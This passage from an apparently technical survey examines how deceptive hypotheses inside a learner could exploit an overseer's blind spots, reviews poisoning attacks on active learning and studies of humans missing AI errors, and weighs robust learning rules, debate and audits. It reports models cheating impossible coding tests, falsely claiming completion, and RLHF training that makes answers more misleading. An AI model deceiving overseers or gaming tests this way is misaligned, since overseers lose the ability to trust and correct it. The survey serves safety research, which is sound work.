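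Cohen replied that luck of this kind should affect benign and malign models alike. A rich class would also contain a benign model that is right about butter, so the relative weight of the two groups would still decide the outcome. He added that an intelligent system could probably combine a model that is right about butter with one that is right about flowers. Demski was concerned that, without the true model in the class, nothing guarantees that some benign model always stays near the top.

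The first premise gives Cohen's reply some force here. The part of a deceptive hypothesis that predicts the accountant's answers would by itself be a human-imitating hypothesis, though Cohen and Christiano disagreed about whether that part would be simpler than the whole hypothesis.

A practical approximation could lack a good human model even if the full class contains one. Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* considered replacing the top set with a group of separately trained neural networks. Hubinger pointed to evidence that networks trained by the same process behave very similarly. If they all made the same error, they would agree, and the learner would not query the human.

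### When the learner only has to imitate

If the target is the overseer's own behaviour, the argument fails at the fourth premise, because the hypothesis that has to survive is the true model of the overseer. That model predicts the overseer's wrong answers as well as the right ones.

Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that the true model stays in the top set also holds however the learner's questions are chosen. At each query, the true model gives the correct probabilities for the reply to that question, so its inverse weight doesn't rise in expectation, even if the queries are steered into the blind spot. The bound on unlikely events therefore still holds relative to the overseer.

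Demski's worry about badly timed questions also applies here, in a different form. Cohen replied that a malign model cannot exploit the timing of its questions. For example, a self-driving car that imitates a human driver might hand over control just before a crash. If the driver would crash on suddenly taking over, an accurate imitator predicts that action and crashes too, whether or not it hands over control.

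Demski answered that a person who has been driving might avoid the accident, while the same person might crash if asked to take over in the middle of a drink. The overseer's behaviour then depends on whether the learner or the overseer has been in control. Cohen and colleagues allow for this dependence when they prove that the true model stays in the top set and that the learner's action probabilities converge to the overseer's. They exclude it when they compare whole histories, including in the bound on unlikely events. An accountant could create the same problem if they would probably question an invoice during a normal day's work but approve it after weeks without seeing a claim.

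Cohen proposed warning the driver a few steps ahead. The driver would sit in a simulator and start acting as though in control, and the learner would record only what happened after control had passed. A small team could serve many cars this way, though some warnings would be false alarms. He thought a driver with five seconds to prepare would crash at about the normal rate. Demski doubted that the procedure was secure against a hypothesis trying to exploit it.

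Other guarantees depend more directly on the overseer's competence. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy mentioned that one of her proofs, about a learner that delegates decisions to an advisor, assumes that the advisor never acts unsafely. She said the result extends to an advisor who acts unsafely with some small probability, provided that this probability is far below the minimum probability that the advisor takes the best action. A blind spot that contains unsafe actions violates even the weaker assumption, because the advisor always takes the unsafe action there.

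### Whether deceptive hypotheses would coordinate

A learner may contain many deceptive hypotheses, and the danger could depend on whether they work together. The dispute in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* began with Christiano's worst case for the number of queries, in which the false hypotheses make errors on different decisions.

Cohen doubted that treacherous hypotheses would spread out their errors like this. Spreading them out would make the human less willing to answer, which would help all the hypotheses. But a hypothesis that errs early gives up its own chance and gains nothing from the others' later success. Some moments also offer much more influence than others, so many hypotheses might err at the same time, and a single answer would remove them all.

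Christiano replied that a competent hypothesis would avoid a crowded moment if the learner was almost certain to ask then. In his example, the human will answer a billion questions and the learner contains two billion competent treacherous hypotheses. The learner can't be more than 50% likely to ask at every one of the two billion best opportunities, so some hypothesis could act when the learner is at most 50% likely to ask. The expected loss is then at least half the harm available at the two-billionth-best opportunity.

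Cohen objected that this count gets the order of events wrong. The learner looks at the hypotheses' predictions first and asks whenever they differ, rather than distributing a fixed budget of questions in advance. It therefore never misses a needed question while the true model is in the top set. A treacherous hypothesis could succeed only if the operators tired of the questions and raised α after the billionth. Until then, other hypotheses would have to keep triggering questions and be discredited by the answers. A large total also didn't trouble Cohen, because he cared about the long-run share of steps that need a question.

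Hubinger asked why deceptive hypotheses couldn't solve this coordination problem. Cohen answered that they act only once and have no causal contact with one another. A hypothesis that defects benefits from the others' restraint as much as one that cooperates. He compared them to people who wait for fruit on public trees to ripen and lose it to anyone willing to eat it slightly early.

Hubinger pointed out that a rich class also contains cooperative hypotheses. They could copy the true model perfectly until the learner stopped consulting it, then all defect at once. Cohen thought that a built-in disposition to cooperate would lengthen a hypothesis's description and so reduce its weight. He also said that with a low enough α, the true model would never drop out, so the hypotheses would never get a chance to defect.

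Another commenter suggested that some deceptive hypotheses might act together without any agreement because their goals could overlap. A hypothesis might rather have any other deceptive hypothesis take control than accept a 0.1% chance of taking control itself and a 99.9% chance that the operators end the experiment. Cohen thought this possible but uncommon, because a world arranged to suit one arbitrary goal would probably contain little of value by the standards of another.

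A further comment described hypotheses with different goals but the same reason to wait. Each behaves well until the human is distracted, and then recommends killing the human. With ten billion equally weighted hypotheses and α = 10⁻⁴, the learner keeps only 10,000 of them. The true model is probably not among these, so the learner carries out the attack without asking. Its later queries go unanswered, and it comes to favour models in which the human always intended to die. With α below one in ten billion, the learner keeps every hypothesis, including the true model, which disagrees with the attack, so the learner asks before acting.

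Cohen's replies are less effective when the overseer has a blind spot and the learner is meant to find the truth. A deceptive hypothesis that predicts the accountant's wrong answer gains weight, and the truthful hypothesis loses weight, which helps the other deceptive hypotheses too. None of them has to lose weight to help the others, so there is no coordination problem. A low α doesn't keep the truthful hypothesis in the top set indefinitely, because enough wrong answers will take it below any fixed threshold. Outside the blind spot, even perfect coordination among the deceptive hypotheses wouldn't prevent a query if one good human-imitating hypothesis remained plausible.

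## Experiments on steered labelling and on systematic human error

No published experiment appears to have placed a deceptive hypothesis inside a learner and recorded which inputs the learner queried. The closest evidence comes from security research showing that outsiders can control which inputs a model sends to people for labelling, and from studies measuring the mistakes people make when they check an AI system's answers.

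### Attacks that control what people label

In *active learning*, a model picks inputs for people to label, usually the ones it is least certain about, and then trains on those labels. An attacker who can add inputs to the pool it picks from may be able to make the model pick them. Two studies from 2021 demonstrated this on the image and audio classifiers of the time, and their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

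*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) describes an attack using altered images that the model must select for labelling, that annotators must give the label the attacker wants, and that must change the model's later behaviour when it trains on them. If the attack works, the model gives the attacker's label to any image carrying a particular faint pattern and classifies ordinary images as before. In simulations with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, success rates reached more than 90%, although altered images made up less than 0.1% of the training data. On two collections of smaller images, the average rates were about 68% and 48%.

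The researchers tested human annotators in June 2020 on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that sends images to paid workers. They mixed 210 altered images with 790 unaltered ones, had three workers label each one, and did not warn the workers about tampering. The workers gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.1% of the altered images, marked the other four "unsure", and gave the correct label to 99.1% of the unaltered images. All the altered images met the service's default criterion for sending an image to a person.

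The annotators labelled the pictures accurately, although Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe them as misled. The attackers had started with genuine pictures of the category they wanted, so an annotator who chose "Rottweiler" was looking at a Rottweiler. The annotators overlooked the pattern the attackers had added. The test is therefore evidence that people miss tampering, but it does not measure how often they misjudge what a picture shows.

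Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, attacked learners that add a small trainable classifier to a large pretrained network. Each learner started with 20 clean examples and chose 500 more for labelling from a pool that included 500 altered ones. Over six combinations of dataset and classifier, the learners picked 94.8% of the altered examples on average. With the simpler of two classifiers, all 500 examples they chose were altered. In one of those runs, only about 1.3% of the pool was altered, so altered examples were more than 70 times as common among the chosen examples as in the pool.

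The annotation was simulated and every label was correct, yet the learners became less accurate. In the worst case, accuracy on test images fell from 86% to 34%. With the same images and a larger classifier, it fell from 84% to 70%. Müller and Böttinger found that retraining the pretrained network along with the classifier removed the effect completely, but this requires many labelled examples, and a learner has very few at the start.

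*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attack on classifiers that were adapting to new kinds of images. The researchers altered 0.5% or 1% of the new images, and the learner obtained labels for a tenth of the pool over ten rounds. As in the Double-Cross study, the attack aimed to make the model give the attacker's label to any image with a hidden pattern. The highest success rate was 94%, but results varied widely. When 0.5% of the images were altered in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best rate was 48.2%, compared with 16.4% when the learner chose images at random.

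The selection figures for that setting resemble the earlier accountant example, in which mistakes affected 0.5% of claims but half of the answers to queries. One common rule selects the images for which the model's top answer has the lowest probability. Under this rule, the learner picked 95.8% of the altered images in the first round. That round covered 1% of the pool, so altered images made up 0.5% of the pool but about 48% of the questions. A rule based on the gap between the model's top two answers was harder to exploit, and picked only 32.4% of the altered images in the first round.

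Even when Zhi and colleagues forced the learner to select every altered image in the first round, the attack worked only 46% of the time. The attacker also needed access to the model. When the researchers prepared images with one model and used them against another, selection and success rates both fell to about the level of random choice, because different models are uncertain about different images.

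None of the three attacks needed a label that was wrong about the input.

| Study | What the attacker could use | Source of labels | Were the labels wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | The model's answers, with or without its confidence | Paid workers in one test, simulation in the others | No, but the workers missed the tampering |
| Müller and Böttinger | The pretrained network, but not the classifier or the selection rule | Simulation | No |
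| Zhi and colleagues | The whole model | Simulation | No |

### Outside attackers and hypotheses inside the learner

These attackers controlled inputs, whereas a deceptive hypothesis controls only its own predictions. A hypothesis also loses weight when it predicts wrongly, but the attackers lost nothing when the model did not select an altered image.

In another respect, a deceptive hypothesis has an easier task than the attackers did. The attackers needed information about a particular model to find inputs that would make it uncertain. A deceptive hypothesis can create the disagreement itself by predicting something different from the truthful hypothesis.

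The harm also arises differently. If the truthful hypothesis is among the learner's candidates, correct labels never contradict it, however the learner chose its questions. Under Kosoy's rule, an attacker who only steered which questions were asked could waste the overseer's time but could not eliminate the truthful hypothesis. A neural network trained in the usual way, however, ends up with one rule that fits its examples, and an attacker can supply correctly labelled examples that a bad rule also fits. A learner that kept both rules would detect when they disagreed and query the overseer again.

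Wasted questions still matter if the overseer can answer only a limited number. Some of Müller and Böttinger's learners used their entire allowance on planted examples. A learner with no questions left would have to wait or act without asking.

The experiments therefore support the claim that a very small share of inputs can dominate the questions a learner asks. They do not test whether wrong answers to those questions would remove a truthful hypothesis, because the answers were correct.

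### Hard questions without an attacker

Selection can also favour difficult questions when nobody has planted them. *dopanim* (2024), a dataset of images of easily confused animals labelled by several people, includes a small test of this. A model started with 100 random images and then repeatedly chose 100 more. People took almost a second longer per image when the model chose the images it was most uncertain about than when it chose at random. The images chosen for uncertainty were probably harder, but the test measured labelling time, not mistakes.

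In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026), an independent researcher, simulated labelling mistakes using datasets about breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. A learner started with 20 correct labels and acquired more until it had 120. With no errors, asking about uncertain cases gave an average accuracy over the whole process that was 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points higher than asking at random.

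Uy then compared two kinds of error with the same average rate across the pool. In one, every label had the same chance of being wrong, and in the other, harder cases had a higher chance. On the tumour data, concentrating errors in hard cases reduced the advantage of asking about uncertain cases by a further 0.8 to 1.3 points at six of the eight error rates tested. It did not reliably reduce the advantage further on the other two datasets. Averaged over the whole process, asking about uncertain cases did no worse than asking at random, even with an average error rate of 30%.

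Uy also tested whether the position of the errors mattered apart from their number, by comparing the learner with another that received about as many wrong labels, spread at random. The concentrated errors did not reliably do more harm than the random ones, and on the telescope data they did less harm at two of the error rates.

Concentrated errors are therefore not always ruinous, but Uy's errors were milder than those in a blind spot. Each label had less than a 45% chance of being wrong, independently of the labels around it, so most labels for similar questions were still likely to be right.

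### How people err when they check an AI system's answers

A deceptive hypothesis can predict the overseer's errors only if those errors follow a pattern. In March 2026, Recchia and colleagues published two experiments and a reanalysis that bear on whether people's errors follow patterns when they check a language model's answers. All three are measurements, though the explanation for the reanalysis's results is partly conjecture.

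The reanalysis used data from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. This seemed to show that people could tell good answers from bad ones by questioning the model. Recchia and colleagues examined 399 attempts at factual questions. People who ended with the right answer averaged 4.5 turns of conversation, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people did not talk to the model. A replication with a stronger model gave the same result. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories that people had no time to read in full.

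They suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they did not. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to ten of the 30 it misses. The person can reach 80 without detecting any mistakes on subjects they don't already know. Once a stronger model also gets those ten right, the person adds nothing. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation between longer conversations and more mistakes, and hard questions could cause both.

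For the first experiment, the researchers wrote or adapted questions that participants probably could not answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Each of the 192 participants answered four. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who talked to a model. People who first read AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

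In their extended version, Recchia and colleagues report that the arguments for both sides improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. The comparison with the model alone needs some caution, because people may have been compared with a stronger model than the one that helped them. The conference version names GPT-3.5 as the model people consulted, whereas the extended version describes the questions as ones that GPT-4 answered with 75% accuracy.

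The main experiment gave participants much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 questions on the same subjects.

1. They stated how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

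Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 75%. The group with the research questions scored 73% and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Twenty minutes of research per question made people no more accurate than accepting every answer would have. But reading the answer and researching it roughly tripled the odds they gave to the correct answer, so they did better than they would have alone.

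Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and again after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so people could tell them from right ones to some extent. Many participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as support. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The research questions were of limited help. Experts judged that only 39% of those written for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

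The errors also appear to have depended more on the question than on the person. Recchia and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the confidence people placed in the correct answer, measured in log odds, and found a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people. If overseers differ this little, a second overseer with a similar background will often find the same questions difficult.

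These results don't establish a blind spot in the strict sense, because each person researched each question only once. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult questions, so the error rates don't provide an estimate of b for the questions an overseer would normally receive.

The results do suggest an easy way for a hypothesis to predict an overseer's mistakes. If people tend to accept an answer they have seen, the hypothesis can predict that they will accept that answer. Neither Kosoy's rule nor Cohen and colleagues' learner requires the overseer to see any hypothesis's answer, so a designer could reduce this risk by hiding the hypotheses' answers. Recchia and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because people may guess what a capable system would say and favour that answer anyway.

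The participants were non-experts checking a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias might be weaker with expert judges or with stronger methods, such as a debate over several turns. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any such method had beaten simply showing people the model's favoured answer and its reasons.

### Training that favours mistakes people miss

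Human errors can also shape the material that people are asked to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, argues that training leaves in place the mistakes reviewers miss, but it reports no experiment that tests this. The argument concerns AI agents that carry out safety research and assumes they are not secretly pursuing their own goals. A deceptive hypothesis would target the overseer's blind spot on purpose, but if the argument is right, ordinary training could have a similar effect without any such aim.

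The paper cites developers' measurements of mistakes in their current models. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models often behave badly on very hard tasks, but not that reviewers miss this behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

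The argument also covers mistakes that share a cause. Suppose ten research papers each find that a new model is safe, but all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. A reviewer who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident, like the learner that counted each approved forgery separately.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured an effect close to the one Bowkis and colleagues predict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are expected to rate highly. In the study, people typically had three to ten minutes to judge whether each of a model's answers was correct. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, rose by 24.1% on questions about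 long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems.

The mistakes that remained after training were therefore harder for these people to catch, as the argument predicts. The test used models from 2024 and judges with little time, so the size of the effect may differ for current systems or more careful reviewers. The judges also reviewed answers written by a model, which resemble a debater's claims more than invoices arriving from outside. For an overseer who reviews a model's own work, a value of b measured before such training could be too low afterwards, even if the overseer's abilities have not changed.

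## Learning rules that tolerate wrong answers to selected queries

A developer who expects some wrong answers can choose a learning rule that tolerates them. The published rules rely on different assumptions about these errors, and those caused by a blind spot satisfy only some of the assumptions.

### How early mistakes can remove the best hypothesis

In *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) study a learner that receives n inputs from μ one at a time and decides for each whether to ask for the answer. They start from RobustCAL, a standard adaptation of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's method to data that no hypothesis fits perfectly.

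1. The learner asks about an input whenever two of its remaining hypotheses disagree.
2. At checkpoints, it counts the answers that contradict each hypothesis and finds the hypothesis with the fewest.
3. It permanently discards every hypothesis whose count exceeds the lowest by more than an allowance for chance.

Chen and colleagues construct a case in which a mild, temporary bias makes this method fail. In an office version, 32,000 of 100,000 claims are judgement calls, and the office should pay half of those and all the rest. One rule pays everything. A slightly worse rule refuses all the judgement calls and 500 clear-cut claims. Correct answers would contradict the first rule 16,000 times and the second 16,500 times. But if the accountant is a little too strict for a while and pays only 15,000 of the judgement calls, the answers contradict the better rule 17,000 times and the worse one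 15,500 times. With two hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the original allowance is about 800, so the learner discards the better rule and can't restore it when the accountant returns to normal.

A learner that sees the answer to every input would recover, because later correct answers would eventually outweigh the early ones.

A larger allowance solves the problem when errors are mild. Chen and colleagues add to the allowance half the number of inputs on which the two hypotheses differ, which is 16,250 in the example, so the learner keeps both. They prove that the learner then keeps the best hypothesis as long as the total corruption at each checkpoint is at most an eighth of the number of inputs so far. The learner makes about as many queries as it would without corruption. But an adversary that corrupts every early answer violates this condition, and the learner can still permanently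 discard the best hypothesis.

### Asking less often instead of discarding

Chen and colleagues' own algorithm, CALruption, never discards a hypothesis. It divides the inputs into epochs, each four times as long as the one before, and queries every input in the first. After each epoch it estimates how much worse each hypothesis is than the best one, then uses these estimates to set the probability of querying each input in the next epoch.

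The learner queries an input relatively often when two hypotheses that both look good disagree about it. It queries less often when one of them looks poor, and each doubling of that hypothesis's estimated disadvantage divides the query probability by four. The probability never reaches zero, so a hypothesis that looks poor because of early wrong answers can still recover.

Asking about some kinds of claims more often than others would distort the estimates, so the learner weights each answer to compensate. If it asks about one in 20 claims of some kind, each of those answers counts 20 times. A few heavily weighted answers could then dominate the total, so the algorithm uses an averaging method that limits the effect of extreme values.

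Let C be the total corruption over the n inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final hypothesis's error exceeds the best available error by at most

ε + 24C/n,

whenever the corruption occurs, provided that n is at least of order 1/ε². If the best hypothesis has error R and the disagreement coefficient is bounded, the number of questions is of order R²n + C, ignoring logarithmic factors. Corruption therefore adds a number of questions roughly proportional to C.

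For example, if the accountant gets all of the first million claims wrong and none of the next 999 million, C is one million and the corruption term is 2.4%. That term keeps shrinking as more claims arrive. The constants are too large for the theorem to guarantee much for smaller samples. With two hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, it requires about 700 million claims. Chen and colleagues note that CALruption, like RobustCAL, is not computationally efficient.

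### Why a blind spot defeats the corruption measure

This bound depends on how C is measured. Chen and colleagues define C as the sum of the corruption in every round. The corruption in a round is the largest difference between an answer's correct and corrupted probabilities over all possible inputs, including those that don't arrive.

If the accountant always approves one kind of forged invoice, the largest difference is 1 in every round, even if only one claim in a million is of that kind. C then equals n and the bound becomes ε + 24, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. RobustCAL's condition fails too, since the corruption is eight times the permitted amount.

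The maximum is a sensible measure for errors that are mild everywhere. If it is small, the answers about every input remain nearly as informative as uncorrupted ones. Chen and colleagues prove that if two hypotheses differ on a share ρ of inputs, corruption shifts the difference between their error rates by at most 2ρ times the average corruption per round. Mild corruption therefore can't make a hypothesis look much better than one that is nearly identical to it.

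A blind spot can reverse such a comparison. The truthful and human-imitating hypotheses differ only in the blind spot, where every answer should favor the truthful one but instead favors the other. With 500 forgeries among 100,000 claims, the accountant's answers contradict the truthful hypothesis 500 times and never contradict the human-imitating one. RobustCAL's enlarged allowance is only about 360 here, so the learner discards the truthful hypothesis.

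One repair is to measure corruption by its average over inputs, which is b per round for a fixed blind spot. Chen and colleagues do not analyse this version, so the following derivation is not theirs. A wrong answer affects the comparison between two hypotheses only if they differ on that input. It then counts as an error for the hypothesis that was right instead of the one that was wrong, which changes the difference between their error counts by two. The blind spot can therefore shift the difference between their error rates by at most 2b.

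This limit is useful when two hypotheses differ widely. Suppose a rule is wrong on 5,000 of the 100,000 claims, including all 500 forgeries. Correct answers would contradict the rule 5,000 times and would never contradict the truthful hypothesis. The accountant's answers contradict the rule 4,500 times and the truthful hypothesis 500 times, so the rule still fits them much worse. The blind spot can therefore hide a rule's errors when they are about as numerous as the forgeries, but not when they are ten times as numerous.

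Replacing the maximum with the average in CALruption's proof would suggest a bound of order ε + b, though each later step would need checking. If the constant of 24 carried over, the corruption term would be 12% for b = 0.5%. Allowing each hypothesis to be contradicted on a share b of all inputs gives an error of about 2b, or 1%. Neither approach can reduce the error to zero, because the average corruption adds up to bn and doesn't shrink as n grows. The accountant's answers also fit two rules that differ throughout the blind spot, so any learner that relies on those answers alone risks an error of at least b/2.

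Unlike permanent elimination, CALruption would still query the accountant about forged invoices at a low rate, so if the accountant learned to recognise forgeries, the new answers could restore the truthful hypothesis. Recovery might be slow, perhaps requiring several times as many claims as the learner had already processed, because each estimate uses the answers from one epoch and the epochs keep getting longer.

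The theorem also assumes that the adversary chooses all its corruption in advance. This holds for a fixed blind spot but not for an overseer who makes more mistakes after a long run of questions. Chen and colleagues do not cover adversaries that react to the learner, and leave them for future work.

### Certified answers and abstention

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that can abstain. When it answers an input, it also gives a corruption budget η. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the correct rule is among the hypotheses and the adversary has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data. This holds even if the adversary knew the input in advance and aimed all its corruption at it.

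To calculate η, the learner finds the best-fitting rule for each possible answer. Suppose it has 1,000 past claims with answers and must decide a new one. Among the rules that give the answer "pay" for the new claim, the best contradicts 12 past answers, while the best rule that gives "refuse" contradicts 60. The learner answers "pay" with η = 5.9%. If at most 59 past answers are wrong, the correct rule contradicts at most 59, so it can't be one that gives "refuse".

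Earlier certificates guaranteed only that an adversary could not have changed the learner's answer. A learner that pays every claim regardless of the data would receive such a certificate, even though many of its answers would be wrong.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that no learner with the same guarantee can certify more inputs. Suppose a rival rule gives a different answer on the new input but differs from the correct rule on at most a fraction 2η of the training data. An adversary can change half of the answers where the two rules differ. Each rule then disagrees with at most a fraction η of the data, so any certified answer would be wrong under one of them. For the malicious noise that Kearns and Li studied, Balcan and colleagues prove a similar limit with η/(1 − η) in place of 2η.

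The learner can still certify over 80% of inputs when 1% of a large dataset is bad, if the inputs are spread evenly over a nine-dimensional ball and each rule divides the ball with a flat boundary.

Suppose the accountant has answered 100,000 claims and, because of a blind spot, wrongly approved all 500 forgeries among them. For a new forged invoice, the human-imitating rule gives "pay" and contradicts no past answers, while the truthful rule gives "refuse" and contradicts 500. The learner answers "pay", with a certificate that this is correct if at most 499 past answers are wrong. The certificate is valid, because its guarantee doesn't cover the actual number, 500. If the office requires certification for 500 wrong answers, the learner abstains. If the office mistakenly believes there are at most 400, it trusts the certificate and pays the forged invoice.

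Narrowing the set of hypotheses can let the learner decide correctly inside the blind spot. Suppose every candidate rule treats all unknown suppliers alike, and the office should refuse all 2,000 of their invoices. The accountant approves 500 convincing forgeries and refuses the other 1,500. The best rule that refuses these invoices contradicts 500 of the accountant's answers, and the best rule that pays them contradicts 1,500. The learner therefore refuses the forgeries, and this decision is certified correct as long as no more than 1,499 answers are wrong.

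A very rich set of hypotheses has the opposite effect and can make the learner abstain on every new input. If the hypotheses are arbitrary programs, then for any new input, some program matches the correct rule everywhere except on that input. The past answers don't provide enough evidence to rule that program out. Kosoy's rule and Cohen and colleagues' learner avoid constant abstention by ignoring hypotheses with too little weight, but that approach requires some assurance that the correct hypothesis has enough weight.

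The learner certifies an answer only if every hypothesis within the budget gives that answer. If the truthful hypothesis is in the set and the budget is large enough to include it, a deceptive hypothesis can make the learner abstain but can't get a wrong answer certified.

### Keeping the budget when the learner selects its questions

Balcan and colleagues extend the method to a learner that chooses which answers to request from a pool of m inputs. The adversary can see these requests and place all ηm of its corrupted examples among them. The learner goes through the pool in order and asks about an input only if hypotheses that have been wrong at most ηm times so far disagree about it. At the end, it certifies an answer only where all the remaining hypotheses agree.

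The correct rule survives whichever examples the learner asks about, because the pool contains at most ηm bad ones. Balcan and colleagues prove that this learner matches or exceeds the certification guarantee of the method that sees every answer. It asks roughly θηm + θd questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, where θ is the disagreement coefficient and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension.

The spending-limit example, in which the accountant applies a limit of €605 instead of €600, shows how the method handles a blind spot. With a pool of 100,000 claims and η = 0.5%, each candidate limit can be contradicted up to 500 times before it is ruled out. After t claims, the answers have contradicted a limit about t times the share of claims that lie between it and €605. The remaining limits therefore disagree about roughly 1,000/t of the claims once t is well above 1,000. Adding this up over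 the pool gives about 5,600 questions.

The surviving limits again run from about €600 to €610, and the learner abstains on claims between those amounts. All 500 or so blind-spot claims are among the 5,600 it asks about. The earlier bound for Kosoy's rule with 500 tolerated mistakes exceeded 100,000 queries because it used no structure in the hypotheses. Limits on a single number have so much structure that the learner can tolerate the same number of mistakes with far fewer queries.

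Balcan and colleagues have a second method for adversaries that can corrupt the pool but can't react to the learner's random choices. The number of questions it needs doesn't grow with the size of the pool, but it guarantees a somewhat smaller certified region. A fixed blind spot fits this weaker model, because the accountant would make the same mistakes whatever the learner asked.

Abstaining only helps if someone other than the accountant decides the remaining claims.

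### Letting a debater overturn answers

In a post for the UK AI Security Institute, Irving suggests a way to make debate tolerate some wrong answers from the human. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a classifier that marks some of the questions the human might receive, up to a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

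The rule protects against false claims if the human errs on at most ε of the questions under μ. Bob can mark exactly those questions and supply the correct answers, so Alice can't win by exploiting the human's mistakes. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

Many true claims fail this test. Suppose the human could receive 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overturn 100 answers. If only 12 questions bear on whether a particular invoice is genuine, Bob can overturn all 12, and Alice loses even when the invoice is genuine and the human would have answered every question correctly. Wei Dai's objection about the oracle for computer programs has the same form. Alice does better with a claim that thousands of answers support, such as one about a supplier's average prices over ten years, because Bob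 can't overturn enough of them.

Lowering ε lets Alice prove more, but the protection ends if ε falls below the human's actual error rate. No value of ε helps with a true claim if Bob may overturn all of the handful of answers it depends on. The rule therefore suits claims with a lot of independent support better than judgements about a single case.

A classifier over all possible questions is also too large for Bob to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the protocol asks Cliff whether to reject the human's answer, then resets him to his saved state. It also tests Cliff on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many answers.

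Cliff would have to work out a great deal before knowing which questions the debate will reach. Irving considers constructing Cliff gradually as the debate proceeds, but different branches can contain overlapping questions, so it is unclear how to divide the permitted rejections among them. If the debaters have limited ability, the protection would cover only sets of errors that they can describe efficiently.

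### Random audits

An audit obtains an answer whether or not the learner's hypotheses disagree. If the office picks claims to audit at random, no hypothesis can influence the selection. Audits also continue after the learner has eliminated the truthful hypothesis and the disagreement queries have stopped.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) makes a related use of randomly timed questions. Its agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations and also, with a fixed probability, at every step. It uses only the random questions to judge which candidate policies predict its human mentor well. Because the timing of these questions is independent of everything else, a policy's errors on them, divided by the asking probability, give an unbiased estimate of its errors over all steps.

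To reveal the blind spot, the audit has to use a more reliable source than the accountant, such as a forensic specialist. Auditing 1% of the 100,000 claims sends the specialist 1,000 claims, including about five of the 500 forgeries. The chance that the audit includes no forgeries is below 1%.

How the learner uses these answers matters as much as whether it gets them. If it weights the specialist's and accountant's answers equally, it has about five correct answers about forgeries and 500 wrong ones, so the truthful hypothesis still loses. If it counts disagreements on the audited claims separately, it finds that the specialist contradicts the human-imitating hypothesis about five times and never contradicts the truthful one.

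Checking only the claims on which plausible hypotheses disagree takes fewer answers than random audits, but the office can do this only while some disagreement remains. Random audits can also find mistakes that all the plausible hypotheses share.

Audits find errors only as often as they sample them. If a deceptive hypothesis has no plausible rival and misbehaves on chosen claims, an audit of 1% of claims catches it after an average of 100 harmful acts. That might be acceptable for small overpayments, but not where a single act could be catastrophic.

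### Second answers and different blind spots

Irving suggests using more expert time to estimate the human's error rate, but experts could also check individual answers. After the accountant has answered, the office could send all 1,000 disputed claims to the specialist, since it doesn't know which 500 answers are wrong. If the specialist recognises 400 of the 500 forgeries and makes no other mistakes, the learner receives 100 wrong answers instead of 500. The truthful hypothesis then needs an allowance of only 0.1% of all claims.

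A second accountant with a different blind spot can also help, even without special expertise. When only one of them is wrong, they disagree, so the office knows it needs better evidence. The learner can treat the disagreement as "I don't know", a reply that Angluin and colleagues showed can be far more useful than a wrong answer.

The benefit of a second accountant depends on how much the two accountants' blind spots overlap. Suppose each is wrong on 500 of the 100,000 claims. If their errors are unrelated, they will share only two or three. If both learned to trust the same kind of letterhead, they might share 300, and 30% of the 1,000 disputed claims would still get the same wrong answer from both. A deceptive hypothesis would gain from differing from the truthful one only on those 300, because the accountants' disagreement would expose the other errors.

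Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that people with similar training may fit the second pattern. The office could look for overseers who rely on different evidence, such as one who examines documents and another who calls suppliers. Two document examiners might each make errors less often but share more of their mistakes.

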